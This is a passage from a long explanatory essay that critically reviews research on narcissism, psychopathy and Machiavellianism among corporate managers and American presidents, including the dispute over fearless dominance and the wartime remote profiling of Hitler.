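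Narcissistic chief executives also seem to learn less from their boards. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a study of 300 large American companies between 1997 and 2006 that used the same kind of indicators. Companies often copy strategies their directors have seen elsewhere. Narcissistic chief executives were more likely to copy firms where they had worked and less likely to follow what their fellow directors had seen. The most narcissistic may even have done the opposite of what those directors had seen, to look superior. This research has kept growing, and *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (2024) calls it one of the "most vibrant conversations" in the study of strategic leadership.

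### American presidents

*The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Smith and colleagues, 2013) studied the 42 presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush, using experts' ratings of each man's personality in the five years before he took office. The presidents averaged 0.78 standard deviations above the public in grandiose narcissism, but their vulnerable narcissism was almost exactly average. Lyndon Johnson scored highest in grandiose narcissism, just ahead of Theodore Roosevelt, and Millard Fillmore scored lowest.

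The presidents' average is almost exactly what a correlation of .16 would predict for the top one in a million. Some of that agreement must be luck. The experts knew their subjects had become president, which may have made ordinary ambition look grandiose. Most had also held other high offices before becoming president, so even a rating from before the presidency could partly reflect the effects of power.

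More narcissistic presidents did somewhat better in historians' surveys of overall greatness, and historians rated them higher for persuading the public, handling crises and setting an agenda. They were also more likely to have won the popular vote. Narcissism accounted for only 2% to 4% of the differences between presidents on each of these measures. More narcissistic presidents also behaved less ethically and were more likely to face impeachment proceedings, with narcissism accounting for 11% and 23% of the differences, respectively. The impeachment figure rests on a few presidents, including Andrew Johnson, Richard Nixon and Bill Clinton, all of whom were more narcissistic than average. The ethics figure may be too high because the same experts rated the presidents' personalities and their conduct.

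Watts and colleagues found that all but one of the benefits disappeared when they controlled for extraversion, and that the harms disappeared when they controlled for low agreeableness. They didn't measure narcissism separately but calculated each president's score from his ratings on parts of extraversion and agreeableness, so controlling for either trait was bound to remove much of the score. That makes the finding less striking, but it still suggests that an outgoing, decent president could have had the advantages without the scandals.

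Grandiose narcissism has also risen among presidents over time, but this trend disappeared when the researchers controlled for a similar rise in extraversion. They suggest that growing media coverage may have put more pressure on politicians to be charismatic and flamboyant. If so, the way a country chooses its leaders affects how narcissistic they are, as the student experiments suggest. Alternatively, experts may just find it easier to recognise narcissism in presidents they have seen on television.

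### Where nobody can remove the leader

Narcissists are somewhat more likely to become leaders but on average no better at leading. Where people can easily replace a leader, choosing a narcissist does them little harm, since they can try the confident candidate and remove him if he disappoints. If one in ten new leaders were highly narcissistic, and these leaders lasted an average of three years before being removed while others lasted ten, highly narcissistic leaders would hold only about 3% of posts at any given time. They would hold 10% if no leader could be removed and all lasted equally long.

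American voters seem to correct some of these mistakes, but not reliably. Narcissism was unrelated to whether a president won re-election. Among presidents who served a single term or less, the more narcissistic were more likely to have run again and lost, though perhaps partly because they were less willing to retire.

Extreme results are also more dangerous where a leader can't be replaced. An investor with shares in 100 companies can tolerate a few reckless chief executives, because one firm's big win may offset another's big loss. A country has only one government, and if its ruler gambles on a war and loses, no other ruler's success will make up for it. A dictator also gets praise whatever he does. If narcissists take more risks when praised and pay little attention to results, this praise will encourage a narcissistic dictator to keep gambling, and nobody can stop him after the first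 loss.

People who hold power for life seldom get it from strangers. A politburo or royal family has usually watched a candidate for decades, and in Ong's groups narcissists had no advantage among people who already knew them. The greater danger may be a leader who charms millions of voters he has never met, then takes control of the courts and the election commission before they change their minds.

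## Are psychopathy and Machiavellianism more common among managers?

Newspapers often report that companies are full of psychopaths, and many of these stories are based on two small studies. In one, a consultant scored American managers on the Psychopathy Checklist. In the other, people who worked in purchasing filled in a questionnaire about themselves.

### Babiak's 203 managers

Paul Babiak had consulted for seven companies in the United States, which let him assess 203 people they had picked for management training. The group ranged from specialists with no staff to 21 chief executives, presidents and division presidents. Babiak scored them for psychopathic traits using his meetings with them, conversations with their bosses, colleagues and subordinates, and personnel records. He had agreed not to tell anyone at the companies exactly what he was studying, so the people he assessed had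 no special reason to hide these traits from him.

Four out of five people scored 3 or less out of 40. But eight people, or 3.9%, scored at least 30, the usual research threshold for psychopathy. About 15% of male offenders reach that threshold.

To compare the managers with the public, Babiak and his co-authors converted the managers' scores to those of a shorter version of the checklist, which other researchers had used on a community sample. After the conversion, 3% of the managers met the threshold (six people rather than eight, perhaps because of rounding), compared with 0.2% of the community sample. This fifteenfold difference is very unreliable because the community sample had 514 people (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021, *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*), so 0.2% of it is one person. At a lower threshold, for "possible" psychopathy, the rates were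 5.9% and 1.2%, about a fivefold difference.

The community sample was also 38% male, while the managers were 78% male. Sanz-García and her co-authors put the rate of psychopathy at 7.9% among men and 2.9% among women. At those rates, the higher share of men alone would make psychopathy about 1.4 times as common among the managers as in the community sample, which explains only a small part of the gap.

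If the figures are right, the average manager scored slightly lower on psychopathy than the average member of the public, but a few managers scored extremely high.

Psychopathy scores had almost no correlation with rank (.02), although they should have risen with it if psychopathy helped people get promoted. High scorers were also no more likely than others to be on the companies' lists of "high potential" employees, though some were on them. Everyone in the sample had already impressed an employer, so these results can't show whether psychopathy helped anyone get that far. But they give little support to the paper's closing prediction that "sour cream will continue to rise to the top".

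The ratings the managers received at work were an odd mixture.

| What colleagues or bosses rated | Correlation with psychopathy score |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | .33 |
| Strategic thinking | .30 |
| Creativity and innovation | .27 |
| Leadership skills | .04 |
| Performance appraisal, usually by the immediate boss | −.41 |
| Management style | −.49 |
| Being a team player | −.71 |

Participants had usually chosen the colleagues who rated them, so even raters whom the high scorers trusted to be kind thought they were bad at teamwork. Companies didn't always act on such opinions. Two high scorers were on probation during the study, one for fighting with his boss and the other for poor technical work, and both took legal action against their employers. Neither of the two people the companies fired had scored high.

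The main objection is that Babiak did all the scoring himself and knew what people at work thought of the managers. The ratings came from company records, but he had already talked to many of the same bosses and subordinates. If they told him that a manager was a bully, he might have given that manager a higher psychopathy score, and the same opinion would have lowered the teamwork rating. The correlation of −.71 is therefore probably too strong. Babiak discussed some cases with Robert Hare, but nobody else scored the managers independently. With only eight people above the threshold, a second assessor who disagreed about three or four of them could have halved the rate.

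### Where "one in five" came from

On 13 September 2016 Nathan Brooks, a doctoral student at Bond University in Australia, presented his research at an Australian Psychological Society conference in Melbourne. The society publicised a study of 261 "corporate professionals" that classed about a fifth of them as psychopathic. The Independent quoted Brooks as saying that this was similar to the figure for prisoners. News coverage soon presented the result as a finding about chief executives.

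The 261 people actually worked in purchasing and supply. They filled in the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, a self-report questionnaire on which charm and steady nerves raise the total, and the researchers counted anyone with a standardised score of at least 65 as a psychopath. Such scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about 7% of the public would reach 65 if scores follow a bell curve. A rate of 21% is about three times that, which would be interesting if others could repeat it. But it can't be compared with the rate among prisoners, whom researchers usually assess with the much stricter checklist. Three other studies in Sanz-García's meta-analysis used different questionnaires and a cut-off of 70, which only about 2% of the public would reach.

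Brooks and his supervisor, Katarina Fritzon, also published a review article that repeated the claim. The journal retracted it in June 2017 for reasons unrelated to the 21% figure. Fritzon told Retraction Watch (2018) that while examining another student's thesis, she had mixed up its pages with Brooks's draft and paraphrased the wrong one. The retraction is therefore not evidence for or against the figure. The figure is still cited, for example in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, which lists it among the highest published rates. Another publication from Bond University, *Problem personalities in the workplace*, acknowledges that very little research had tested popular ideas about psychopaths in business.

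Sanz-García and her co-authors combined the purchasing staff with Babiak's managers and 204 employees of an Australian advertising agency, and estimated that 12.9% of people in organisations are psychopaths (interval 3.2% to 24.7%). This isn't a rate for leaders, because nearly half of the agency's employees had low-level jobs. Similar methods gave an estimate of 8.1% for university students.

Another popular claim is that chief executives are the most psychopathic profession. It appears to come from an online survey by the psychologist Kevin Dutton, in which 5,400 people filled in a questionnaire and gave their occupation. Chief executives came first, but priests, chefs and civil servants were also in the top ten. The ranking doesn't show how many people in any of these jobs are psychopaths, and because the participants volunteered, they may not be typical of their professions.

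### Psychopathy and becoming a leader

Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé were suspicious of the headlines about chief executives, according to Iowa State University (2018), where Credé works. They pooled 92 samples in *Shall we serve the dark lords?* (2019) and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Credé said there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths staff every executive suite.

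If psychopathy had a correlation of just .10 with how far people rise, about 5% of the top one in 1,000 would score more than two standard deviations above the public's average, roughly twice the share in the public. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a community survey of 3,387 people, found a correlation of .13 between psychopathy scores and the number of leadership positions people had held. The correlation was .15 for the bold part of psychopathy but only .05 for coldheartedness. However, holding more positions doesn't always mean rising further, because a manager who gets fired and talks his way into a new job every two years will have held more of them than one who stays and does well. People with higher total psychopathy scores also earned slightly less, which one would not expect if they were rising faster.

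Landay and Harms report that, in their pooled results, psychopathic tendencies made men more likely to become leaders, while women with such tendencies were rated worse as leaders. Men's ratings did not fall in the same way. "Men are getting away with it," Harms said. If that is right, an average across both sexes will understate how much psychopathy helps men, who hold most of the highest offices. But the men and women in these studies may have worked in different industries and at different ranks, so bias among raters may not be the whole explanation.

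Landay and Harms also found signs that leaders with moderate psychopathic tendencies do best, perhaps because some boldness helps a leader make hard decisions. They think too much produces fear instead of productivity. Their measures of effectiveness included some leaders' ratings of themselves, which could make the harm look smaller than it is.

Employees "really, really disliked" working for such leaders, but that dislike often doesn't stop the leaders' careers. Credé and his co-authors believe that victims tend to find another job rather than report the abuse. A director who looks only at quarterly results may therefore see a successful manager with rather high staff turnover.

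### Psychopathy and doing the job well

O'Boyle and colleagues found that psychopaths do somewhat worse work on average, which should count against them at promotion. Lenke Roth and Ute-Christine Klehe have since published an analysis in the Journal of Applied Psychology that pooled 166 samples with 49,350 people (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*). They found that people with more psychopathic traits did their own tasks less well, gave colleagues less voluntary help and did more deliberate harm, such as bullying and sabotage.

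Most of the damage came from secondary psychopathy, which means being impulsive, hostile and easily upset, rather than primary psychopathy, which means being cold, fearless and domineering. An employer who fires people for outbursts and missed deadlines will therefore tend to remove the impulsive psychopaths and keep the calm ones. Roth and Klehe also found that the effects varied with rank, so a result from junior staff may not hold for directors.

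More power may make a callous manager more harmful. PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds* (2023) describes Iris Kranefeld's research on middle managers in Germany, which examined whether the effects of a leader's meanness depend on how much power the job carries. The managers nominated the boss and subordinates who rated them, which may have biased the results. The design also couldn't show cause and effect.

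### Machiavellian managers

*In the Service of the Prince* (Alexander Marbut, Harms and Credé, 2025) found no consistent advantage or penalty for Machiavellians across 163 samples and 510,925 people. It tested the theory that Machiavellians should do better than psychopaths because they plan ahead and look after their reputations. Marbut told Dolan (2025), in *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders*, that Machiavellians were about as likely as anyone else to look like potential leaders, get leadership positions, and seem effective to their bosses and coworkers.

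Their subordinates, however, reported more abuse and burnout, and less satisfaction with their jobs. A leader's Machiavellianism accounted for nearly half of the variance in how followers rated their relationship with the leader, which implies a correlation of roughly −.7. It accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in abusive supervision, a correlation of at least .5. These effects are huge for a personality trait and probably overestimated, since many of the measures were subjective and open to the same halo effect as ratings of narcissistic bosses, but at least part of them is very likely real.

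Marbut says peers and supervisors tend not to know how vicious the worst cases are, so the people who decide on promotions often have the least useful information. Marbut recommends interviewing subordinates, but only with an absolute guarantee of anonymity.

Researchers disagree about whether people eventually find Machiavellians out. Cunha, Clegg and colleagues argue in *Drawing on the Dark Triad to Teach Effective Leadership Is Dangerous, Irresponsible* that Machiavellians' success may be short-lived because co-workers learn from being deceived. Marbut found that Machiavellians' reputations stayed stable, and that those who had been in their jobs a long time even tended to seem ethical. He thinks they may have changed their organisation's norms or won people over to their view of the world. Companies may also have already removed the ones who seemed unethical, leaving only the more presentable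 ones to study.

The Machiavellians were surprisingly frank in describing themselves as unethical and inconsiderate, apparently because they think conventional morality is naive. This makes it a little more believable that politicians answer such questionnaires honestly, although a candidate for office has more to lose. One weakness of the meta-analysis is that existing Machiavellianism scales are hard to tell apart from psychopathy scales. Marbut considers the traits distinct, describing Machiavellians as cautious and unrewarding company and psychopaths as reckless and often fun.

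### What an average near zero can hide

As with narcissism, an average near zero may hide gains for some people and losses for others. *Machiavellian Leader Effectiveness* (2022) studied 153 leaders, their superiors, and 287 of their subordinates. Machiavellians with strong political skill (a talent for reading and influencing people at work) succeeded at "transformational" leadership, which inspires followers with a vision.

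If some Machiavellians are skilled and others clumsy, Machiavellianism can make no overall difference to first promotions yet be more common at the top of a hierarchy. Suppose a fifth of highly Machiavellian employees are skilled and 1.2 times as likely as an ordinary colleague to win each promotion, while the other four-fifths are clumsy and only 0.95 times as likely. Highly Machiavellian employees as a group would then win first promotions at the same rate as ordinary colleagues (0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 1), but the skilled would make up a larger share of the group after each promotion. After ten promotions, highly Machiavellian people would be about 1.7 times as common as at the bottom, and over 70% of them would be skilled.

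A study of new supervisors would not detect this. The numbers are invented, and the real pattern could be the reverse if boards vet candidates for the top jobs more carefully than companies vet candidates for supervisor. The setting also matters. Cunha and his co-authors cite evidence that Machiavellians do better in loosely organised workplaces than in ones with clear rules, and a founder's start-up or a new regime may have very few rules.

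A leader can do well personally while the organisation fails. Richard Fuld earned about $500 million in his last eight years at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which collapsed under his leadership in 2008. Whether he would count as a success in a study depends on whether it measures careers or company results.

WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes a study in which researchers scored six chief executives on the Psychopathy Checklist, including Fuld, Jeffrey Skilling of Enron and Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom. Courts convicted all of them except Fuld. Because the researchers chose companies known for scandals, even six very high scores would not show how common psychopathy is among chief executives in general. Babiak's sample is less biased in this respect, but its 21 presidents and chief executives are far too few to estimate the rate. The sample would be expected to include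 about one psychopath if the true rate were 4%, and most likely none if it were 1%. To distinguish those rates with reasonable confidence, researchers would need to assess about 200 randomly chosen chief executives, and most of those chosen would have to agree to take part.

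## The successful psychopath and the dispute over fearless dominance

The link between psychopathy and becoming a leader may be weak because only one part of psychopathy helps people rise. Some psychologists think this part is a mix of social boldness, physical fearlessness and low anxiety, which they call fearless dominance or boldness. In the community survey of 3,387 people, bolder people had held more leadership positions, while coldheartedness made little difference. Psychologists disagree about whether boldness belongs to psychopathy at all, and if it doesn't, a preference for bold leaders is much less alarming.

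### From Cleckley to boldness

In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described psychopaths as dishonest, unreliable people without remorse who nevertheless seemed charming, poised and free of anxiety. *On the trail of the elusive successful psychopath* (Smith, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2014) recounts one of his cases, a businessman who did well through charm and risk-taking but had occasional affairs and drinking sprees.

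For decades afterwards, researchers studied psychopaths mostly in prisons. In the 1970s the psychologist Cathy Widom looked for them outside prison, in Boston, with a newspaper advertisement for "charming, aggressive, carefree people" who were irresponsible but good at handling others. About two-thirds of her sample met the criteria for sociopathy, an informal term for something close to psychopathy. Several were business managers or investment bankers, but many in the sample reported arrests. The advertisement was bound to attract irresponsible people, and a disciplined psychopath with a good job had little reason to answer it.

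The psychologist David Lykken called psychopaths and heroes "twigs from the same branch". In his theory, children learn to behave partly because they fear punishment, so a child who feels little fear is harder to bring up. Such a child may become a psychopath with ordinary parenting but a hero with unusually good parenting. Lykken thought the Victorian explorer Richard Burton had a talent for psychopathy. Burton travelled to Mecca in disguise, and after escaping an enemy's planned attack he said he was flattered that so many people had come to kill him.

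The evidence for this theory is thin. Among 96 prisoners, the bolder ones reported more heroic acts, such as breaking up fights, but bold people tend to be narcissistic and may exaggerate their heroism. Police officers and firefighters scored higher on boldness than prisoners did, which might only mean that timid people avoid those jobs. *Examining the Association between Psychopathic Traits and Fearlessness* notes that evidence is still limited for Lykken's claim that fearlessness is a core feature of psychopathy.

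The modern version of the idea came from the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, which the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld helped to develop. In 2003 researchers found that seven of its eight scales fell into two groups. The first, fearless dominance, combined social potency, fearlessness and stress immunity. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* quotes a typical item: "I can remain calm in situations that would make many other people panic". The second, impulsive antisociality, also called self-centred impulsivity, combined egocentricity, rebelliousness, blaming others and a failure to plan. The eighth scale, coldheartedness, fitted neither group. *Evaluating the Structure of Psychopathic Personality Traits* pooled data on more than 18,000 people and generally supported this division.

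In 2009 Christopher Patrick and two colleagues proposed that psychopathy consists of boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Boldness in their model means staying calm under pressure, recovering quickly from stress, being confident with people and tolerating danger. Meanness covers callousness, cruelty and exploiting others, and disinhibition covers impulsiveness and poor self-control. They thought boldness would be especially useful for identifying people with psychopathic tendencies who become leaders.

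### What counts as success

Researchers use "successful psychopath" to describe quite different people. Some mean anyone with the full set of traits who has stayed out of prison, like many of Widom's volunteers. By that standard, a man who can't keep a job and has cheated all his friends counts as successful if he has avoided prison. We can therefore learn little from this group about who runs companies or countries.

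Others use "successful psychopath" to mean a callous person with enough self-discipline to build a career. In a 2010 study, psychologists and lawyers rated successful psychopaths as dishonest, arrogant and hard-hearted. The main difference from criminal psychopaths was that they were rated more conscientious. A ruler like this could be extremely dangerous, because he could carry out a cruel plan over many years. But the ratings may partly reflect the definition, because someone asked to think of a successful psychopath will look for a callous person with the discipline to succeed.

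A person can also be bold without being especially callous or impulsive. Such people may do well in politics, but it seems odd to call them psychopaths. Some researchers go further and call the term "successful psychopath" an oxymoron, because a personality disorder has to impair someone's life. Smith and her colleagues reply that some people with bipolar disorder achieve remarkable things in art and science.

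### Forty-two presidents

In *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) tested the idea on the 42 American presidents in Watts's study of narcissism, using the same experts' ratings of what each man was like before he took office. The 121 experts, who were biographers, journalists and scholars, completed a 596-item questionnaire for one or more presidents, producing 177 sets of ratings, or about four per president.

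The experts did not know that anyone would use their answers to study psychopathy. The questionnaire included a standard 240-item test of the Big Five, and Lilienfeld and his co-authors used formulas to turn those answers into psychopathy scores. Earlier researchers had worked out the formulas for fearless dominance and impulsive antisociality from people who took both a Big Five test and a psychopathy test, and the formulas accounted for 68% to 79% of the variation in those people's psychopathy scores. Two further scores estimated the two halves of the Psychopathy Checklist: an interpersonal and emotional core, which includes guiltlessness, grandiosity and glib charm, and an impulsive, antisocial way of life.

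| Estimated score | Presidents' average above the public's, in standard deviations | Correlation between two experts rating the same president | Link with overall performance in 12 polls | Link with impeachment resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearless dominance | .42 | .56 | Better | None found |
| Interpersonal and emotional core | .74 | .31 | None found | More |
| Impulsive antisociality | .06 | .34 | None found | More |
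| Antisocial way of life | .13 | .42 | None found | More |

Fearless dominance accounted for about 4% of the differences in historians' ratings of how well presidents performed (a correlation of about .2). It was linked slightly more strongly to persuading the public (6.4%), setting an agenda (5.4%) and taking risks (5.4%). Bolder presidents did not rate better or worse for integrity or moral authority. Eight of the 62 historians in one poll had also rated the presidents' personalities, but leaving them out changed the results little. Two British polls gave similar, slightly weaker results.

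Experts who knew that a president had succeeded may have remembered him as bolder than he was. Lilienfeld and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the results, partly because fearless dominance was also linked to good relations with Congress, which boldness doesn't obviously produce. But a biographer who knows that a president got his bills through Congress may well describe him as confident and persuasive. Bolder presidents also tended to serve slightly longer, and historians rate long-serving presidents more highly. When the researchers allowed for time in office, the link with overall performance became too weak to distinguish from chance, although the links with persuasion and leadership ability remained.

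Impulsive antisociality had no clear link with historians' ratings of performance, but presidents who scored higher on it faced more impeachment resolutions and tolerated more unethical behaviour among their subordinates. They also scored worse on a scale of bad conduct covering bullying, stealing, affairs and abuse of power. As with narcissism, the links with conduct are probably overstated because the same experts rated both the trait and the conduct, but the impeachment resolutions come from the historical record. The lack of a clear link with performance is weak evidence that none exists, because experts agreed less about this trait. By a standard formula, averaging four experts' ratings would give a reliability of about .84 for fearless dominance but only .67 for impulsive antisociality.

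Theodore Roosevelt was the boldest president, followed by John F. Kennedy, Franklin Roosevelt and Ronald Reagan. Theodore Roosevelt was only slightly above the presidents' average on impulsive antisociality, so Lilienfeld and his co-authors don't consider him a psychopath. William Howard Taft was the least bold. He once told his wife that politics made him sick, but he became president after Theodore Roosevelt picked him as his successor. A timid candidate may therefore win high office if a bold politician sponsors him.

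### The gap that boldness does not explain

The presidents differed more from the public on the interpersonal and emotional core of psychopathy than on fearless dominance, the trait for which the study is best known. If both groups vary by the same amount, the gap of .74 standard deviations in the core would put about 10% of presidents more than two standard deviations above the public's average, compared with 2.3% of the public. The gap in fearless dominance would put about 6% of presidents above that level. If presidents are the top one in a million at rising to power, a correlation of about .15 between the core traits and rising would produce the gap in the core, and a correlation of about .08 would produce the gap in fearless dominance.

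Lilienfeld and his co-authors describe the core as one of the more useful, or at least less harmful, sides of psychopathy. Yet presidents who scored higher on it faced more impeachment resolutions and behaved worse. They were also more likely to have won by a landslide, which might mean voters reward some of these traits. But the researchers tested so many combinations of traits and outcomes that a few would look meaningful by chance.

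A preference for bold leaders can't explain much of this gap. Boldness and the core correlated at only .16 among the presidents, so choosing people who are .42 standard deviations bolder than average should raise the core score by about .07 (.16 × .42), a tenth of what the researchers found. The same calculation works well for impulsive antisociality, whose correlation of .09 with boldness predicts a gap of .04, close to the actual .06. The correlations may differ in the general population, but they would have to differ enormously to explain the gap in the core.

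Part of the gap may come from who did the rating. The questionnaire's publishers designed this version for friends, relatives and acquaintances, who may describe an ordinary man more kindly than a biographer describes a president. The presidents' high narcissism scores aren't independent evidence, because researchers calculated them from the same ratings. Still, the study gives no good reason to conclude that presidents stand out only for the harmless part of psychopathy.

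### "Stable extraversion"

*An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network* (Miller and Lynam, 2011) pooled 61 samples to see what each of the inventory's two factors correlates with. It argued that fearless dominance, one of these factors, isn't a good measure of psychopathy.

| What researchers measured | Correlation with fearless dominance | Correlation with impulsive antisociality |
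|---|---|---|
| Total score on other psychopathy scales | .16 | .51 |
| Antisocial behaviour | .12 | .36 |
| Aggression | −.04 | .42 |
| Substance use | .07 | .26 |
| Extraversion | .50 | −.11 |
| Neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood | −.50 | .30 |
| Agreeableness | −.10 | −.49 |
| Conscientiousness | about 0 | −.51 |

A person high in fearless dominance is typically outgoing and calm, but hardly more aggressive or disagreeable than anyone else. Miller and Lynam call this "stable extraversion" and compare it to happiness and self-esteem. Fearless dominance also had almost no correlation with impulsive antisociality (.05), so people high in it are about as likely as others to be impulsive and selfish.

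Patrick suggested that fearless dominance captures the mask in the title of Cleckley's book, *The Mask of Sanity*. Miller and Lynam answer that a mask has to hide something. Cleckley thought the psychopath's charm hid a person who failed disastrously at ordinary life, whereas most people high in fearless dominance have no such failure to hide. Cleckley also wrote at length about 11 conditions that doctors might confuse with psychopathy, and being a successful, well-adjusted person was not among them.

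Lilienfeld, Patrick, Benning and colleagues (2012) replied in *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy*. They quote Cleckley's remark that the typical psychopath "looks like the real thing", meaning a happy, well-adjusted person. They also compare psychopathy with hypomania, a state of unusually high energy and mood. One part of a hypomania questionnaire is associated with well-being and less depression, and they think removing it for that reason would be absurd.

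Their main argument is that boldness makes someone a psychopath only when combined with meanness, disinhibition or both, so they wouldn't expect bold people in general to commit more crimes. They also say the theory needs boldness to explain why so many people find psychopaths appealing, since someone who was only mean and impulsive would be a poor con artist.

Some evidence from prisons supports them. Among prisoners whom the Psychopathy Checklist classed as psychopaths, researchers found a calm group and an anxious, aggressive group. The calm group averaged .88 standard deviations higher in fearless dominance. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used traits such as anxiety to form the groups, and low anxiety is part of fearless dominance. But another study of offenders found that calm and anxious psychopaths also differed (.55) in social potency alone,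 which is mainly about influencing people.

The two sides also disagree about how closely boldness correlates with other psychopathy scales. Patrick and colleagues point to a correlation of .53 between fearless dominance and the interpersonal half of one scale, but another widely used scale barely correlates with fearless dominance. They explain the difference by how much boldness each scale contains. This explanation is probably right, but then the correlations can't show whether psychopathy scales should include boldness.

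If boldness matters only in combination, it should make more difference among people who are already callous or impulsive. A bold bully, for example, might do much more harm than a timid one, while a bold person who is kind does none. According to a footnote in the reply, published tests had found no such effect of combining fearless dominance with impulsive antisociality. The theory still needs that evidence, although such effects are hard to detect in small samples and the tests concerned outcomes such as diagnoses, personality and bodily responses rather than how far someone rises.

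### Evidence since the exchange

Later research has mostly supported Miller and Lynam's account of what boldness correlates with. *An examination of the Triarchic Model of psychopathy's nomological network* (Sleep, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of the model, which divides psychopathy into boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Meanness and disinhibition were strongly linked to other measures of psychopathy and to harmful behaviour, while boldness was linked mainly to good adjustment. Miller and Lynam co-wrote the paper, so it wasn't an independent check. The analysis also found that meanness and disinhibition were hard to tell apart, which is a problem for a model that treats them as separate.

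*Dissociable Effects of Psychopathic Traits on Executive Functioning* found that people outside the criminal justice system were bolder than offenders, and that meanness and disinhibition, rather than boldness, explained reoffending. The result would be the same if bold criminals were better at avoiding arrest. *Investigating the Validity Evidence of the Swedish TriPM in High Security Prisoners* found that bolder prisoners had more antisocial behaviour, even after the researchers controlled for meanness and disinhibition. Boldness may make violent men more violent without having the same effect on other people, which would fit Lilienfeld's view. But a sample of high-security prisoners can't show how boldness affects people outside that group.

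Boldness may also give callous people access to more people, make deception easier and help them avoid detection, an argument set out in *Interactive and curvilinear relations between psychopathic traits and externalizing* (Weiss et al., 2019). If so, studies of arrests and convictions would miss much of the harm. To test this, researchers would need another way to observe the harm, such as confidential reports from subordinates.

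Psychologists still disagree about the components of psychopathy. *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory* includes boldness alongside emotional coldness, manipulation and disinhibition. *A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy* argues that psychopathy is mainly low agreeableness, followed by low conscientiousness. Van Til, Sharpe and colleagues (2022) found in *Examining the Validity and Factor Structure of the Triarchic Model of Psychopathy* that six factors fit the questionnaire for boldness, meanness and disinhibition better than three. If boldness has several parts, ease with people may help a politician far more than a taste for physical danger.

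The disagreement extends beyond boldness. Lilienfeld (2014) notes that some scholars deny that disinhibition is a true part of psychopathy, and that Cleckley did not regard extreme meanness as typical of psychopaths. The dispute is therefore partly about how to use the word "psychopathy". In Scientific American's *Seeking a Chief Exec with the Right Stuff?*, Lilienfeld said he would not call a bold president a "partial psychopath". He also agreed that researchers could have made the same discovery about presidents by studying fearlessness, without starting from psychopathy.

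The label still affects how people read the scores. In Scientific American's *Would You Vote for a Psychopath?*, Kevin Dutton describes asking biographers to fill in a short form of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory for historical figures. Hitler's total was very high, but Jesus and Saint Paul also scored notably high. Because the total counts courage and calm as signs of psychopathy, readers can infer very little from it about whether someone is dangerous.

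### What comes with a bold leader

How much leaders' boldness should worry people depends on whether bold people also tend to be callous. If the two traits are unrelated and voters choose only for boldness, callous people will be no more common among leaders than among the public. But the callous people who do become leaders will be unusually bold, so they will seem calmer and more likeable than most callous people. Voters may fail to recognise them if they expect callous people to look angry or unstable.

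Boldness and callousness may also have a common cause. *Addressing the Complex Links between Psychopathy and Childhood Maltreatment* describes boldness as unrelated to disinhibition but rooted, like meanness, in low fear. If so, a preference for fearless leaders would also select for some extra callousness but little extra impulsiveness. The presidents' scores roughly fit this pattern, but their boldness and their interpersonal core correlated too weakly for a shared root to explain most of the gap.

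Boldness is a trait that dangerous people sometimes share, but it would be more worrying if callousness itself helped people win. Researchers could test this by checking whether winners are more callous than equally bold rivals who lost. Nobody has done this for presidents. The closest evidence is Anderson's study of former students, in which disagreeable people had no clear advantage, but elections may differ from ordinary careers.

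A bold ruler can be dangerous without being cruel. In July 1940 Winston Churchill ordered the navy to destroy French warships at Mers-el-Kébir if their admiral would not keep them out of German hands, and the attack killed about 1,300 French sailors. Dutton treats the decision as an example of useful fearlessness because it helped convince Roosevelt that Britain would fight on. An equally fearless leader with worse judgement could start a war that a more anxious one would avoid. Lilienfeld and his co-authors found no sign that the boldest presidents performed worse, but acknowledge there may have been too few extremely bold presidents to tell.

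## Judging leaders' personalities from a distance, and the Goldwater rule

The experts who rated the American presidents' personalities never examined them, and most of the presidents had been dead for generations. Judging someone's personality from records, speeches or other people's ratings is called remote assessment. Few politicians will take a personality test, so most of the 40 studies that Smith and colleagues reviewed used this approach. Most claims about dark traits in presidents and dictators are therefore only as reliable as these methods. American psychiatrists have argued since the 1960s about whether they should make such judgements in public.

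### The wartime profiles of Hitler

In 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, America's wartime intelligence agency, asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer what kind of man Hitler was and what he would do if Germany began to lose. Langer and his colleagues read what others had written about Hitler and interviewed people in North America who had known him, including a former Nazi rival and the doctor who had treated his mother. They concluded that he was probably a "neurotic psychopath", using "psychopath" more loosely than psychologists do now.

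Langer listed eight ways Hitler's career might end and judged suicide the most plausible. Henry Murray, a Harvard psychologist who wrote a separate profile for the OSS, pictured Hitler waiting in his mountain retreat until enemy troops arrived, then blowing up the retreat and himself. In April 1945 Hitler shot himself in a bunker in Berlin as Soviet soldiers closed in.

Predicting Hitler's suicide is the most famous success of remote assessment, but it required little psychology, because he had threatened suicide several times, as both profiles noted. Langer thought a military revolt unlikely, yet in July 1944 German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power. Langer also took seriously a rumour that Hitler had a Jewish grandfather, for which historians have found no good evidence, and described a sexual perversion partly on the word of the former rival, who had a strong motive to invent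 it.

### Profiles for the CIA

Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist, profiled foreign leaders for the CIA for more than 20 years. He reconstructed each leader's life, looked for patterns in how the leader had handled earlier crises, and used them to predict how the leader would negotiate or respond to threats. Before the 1978 Camp David talks, Post's team prepared profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat for President Carter.

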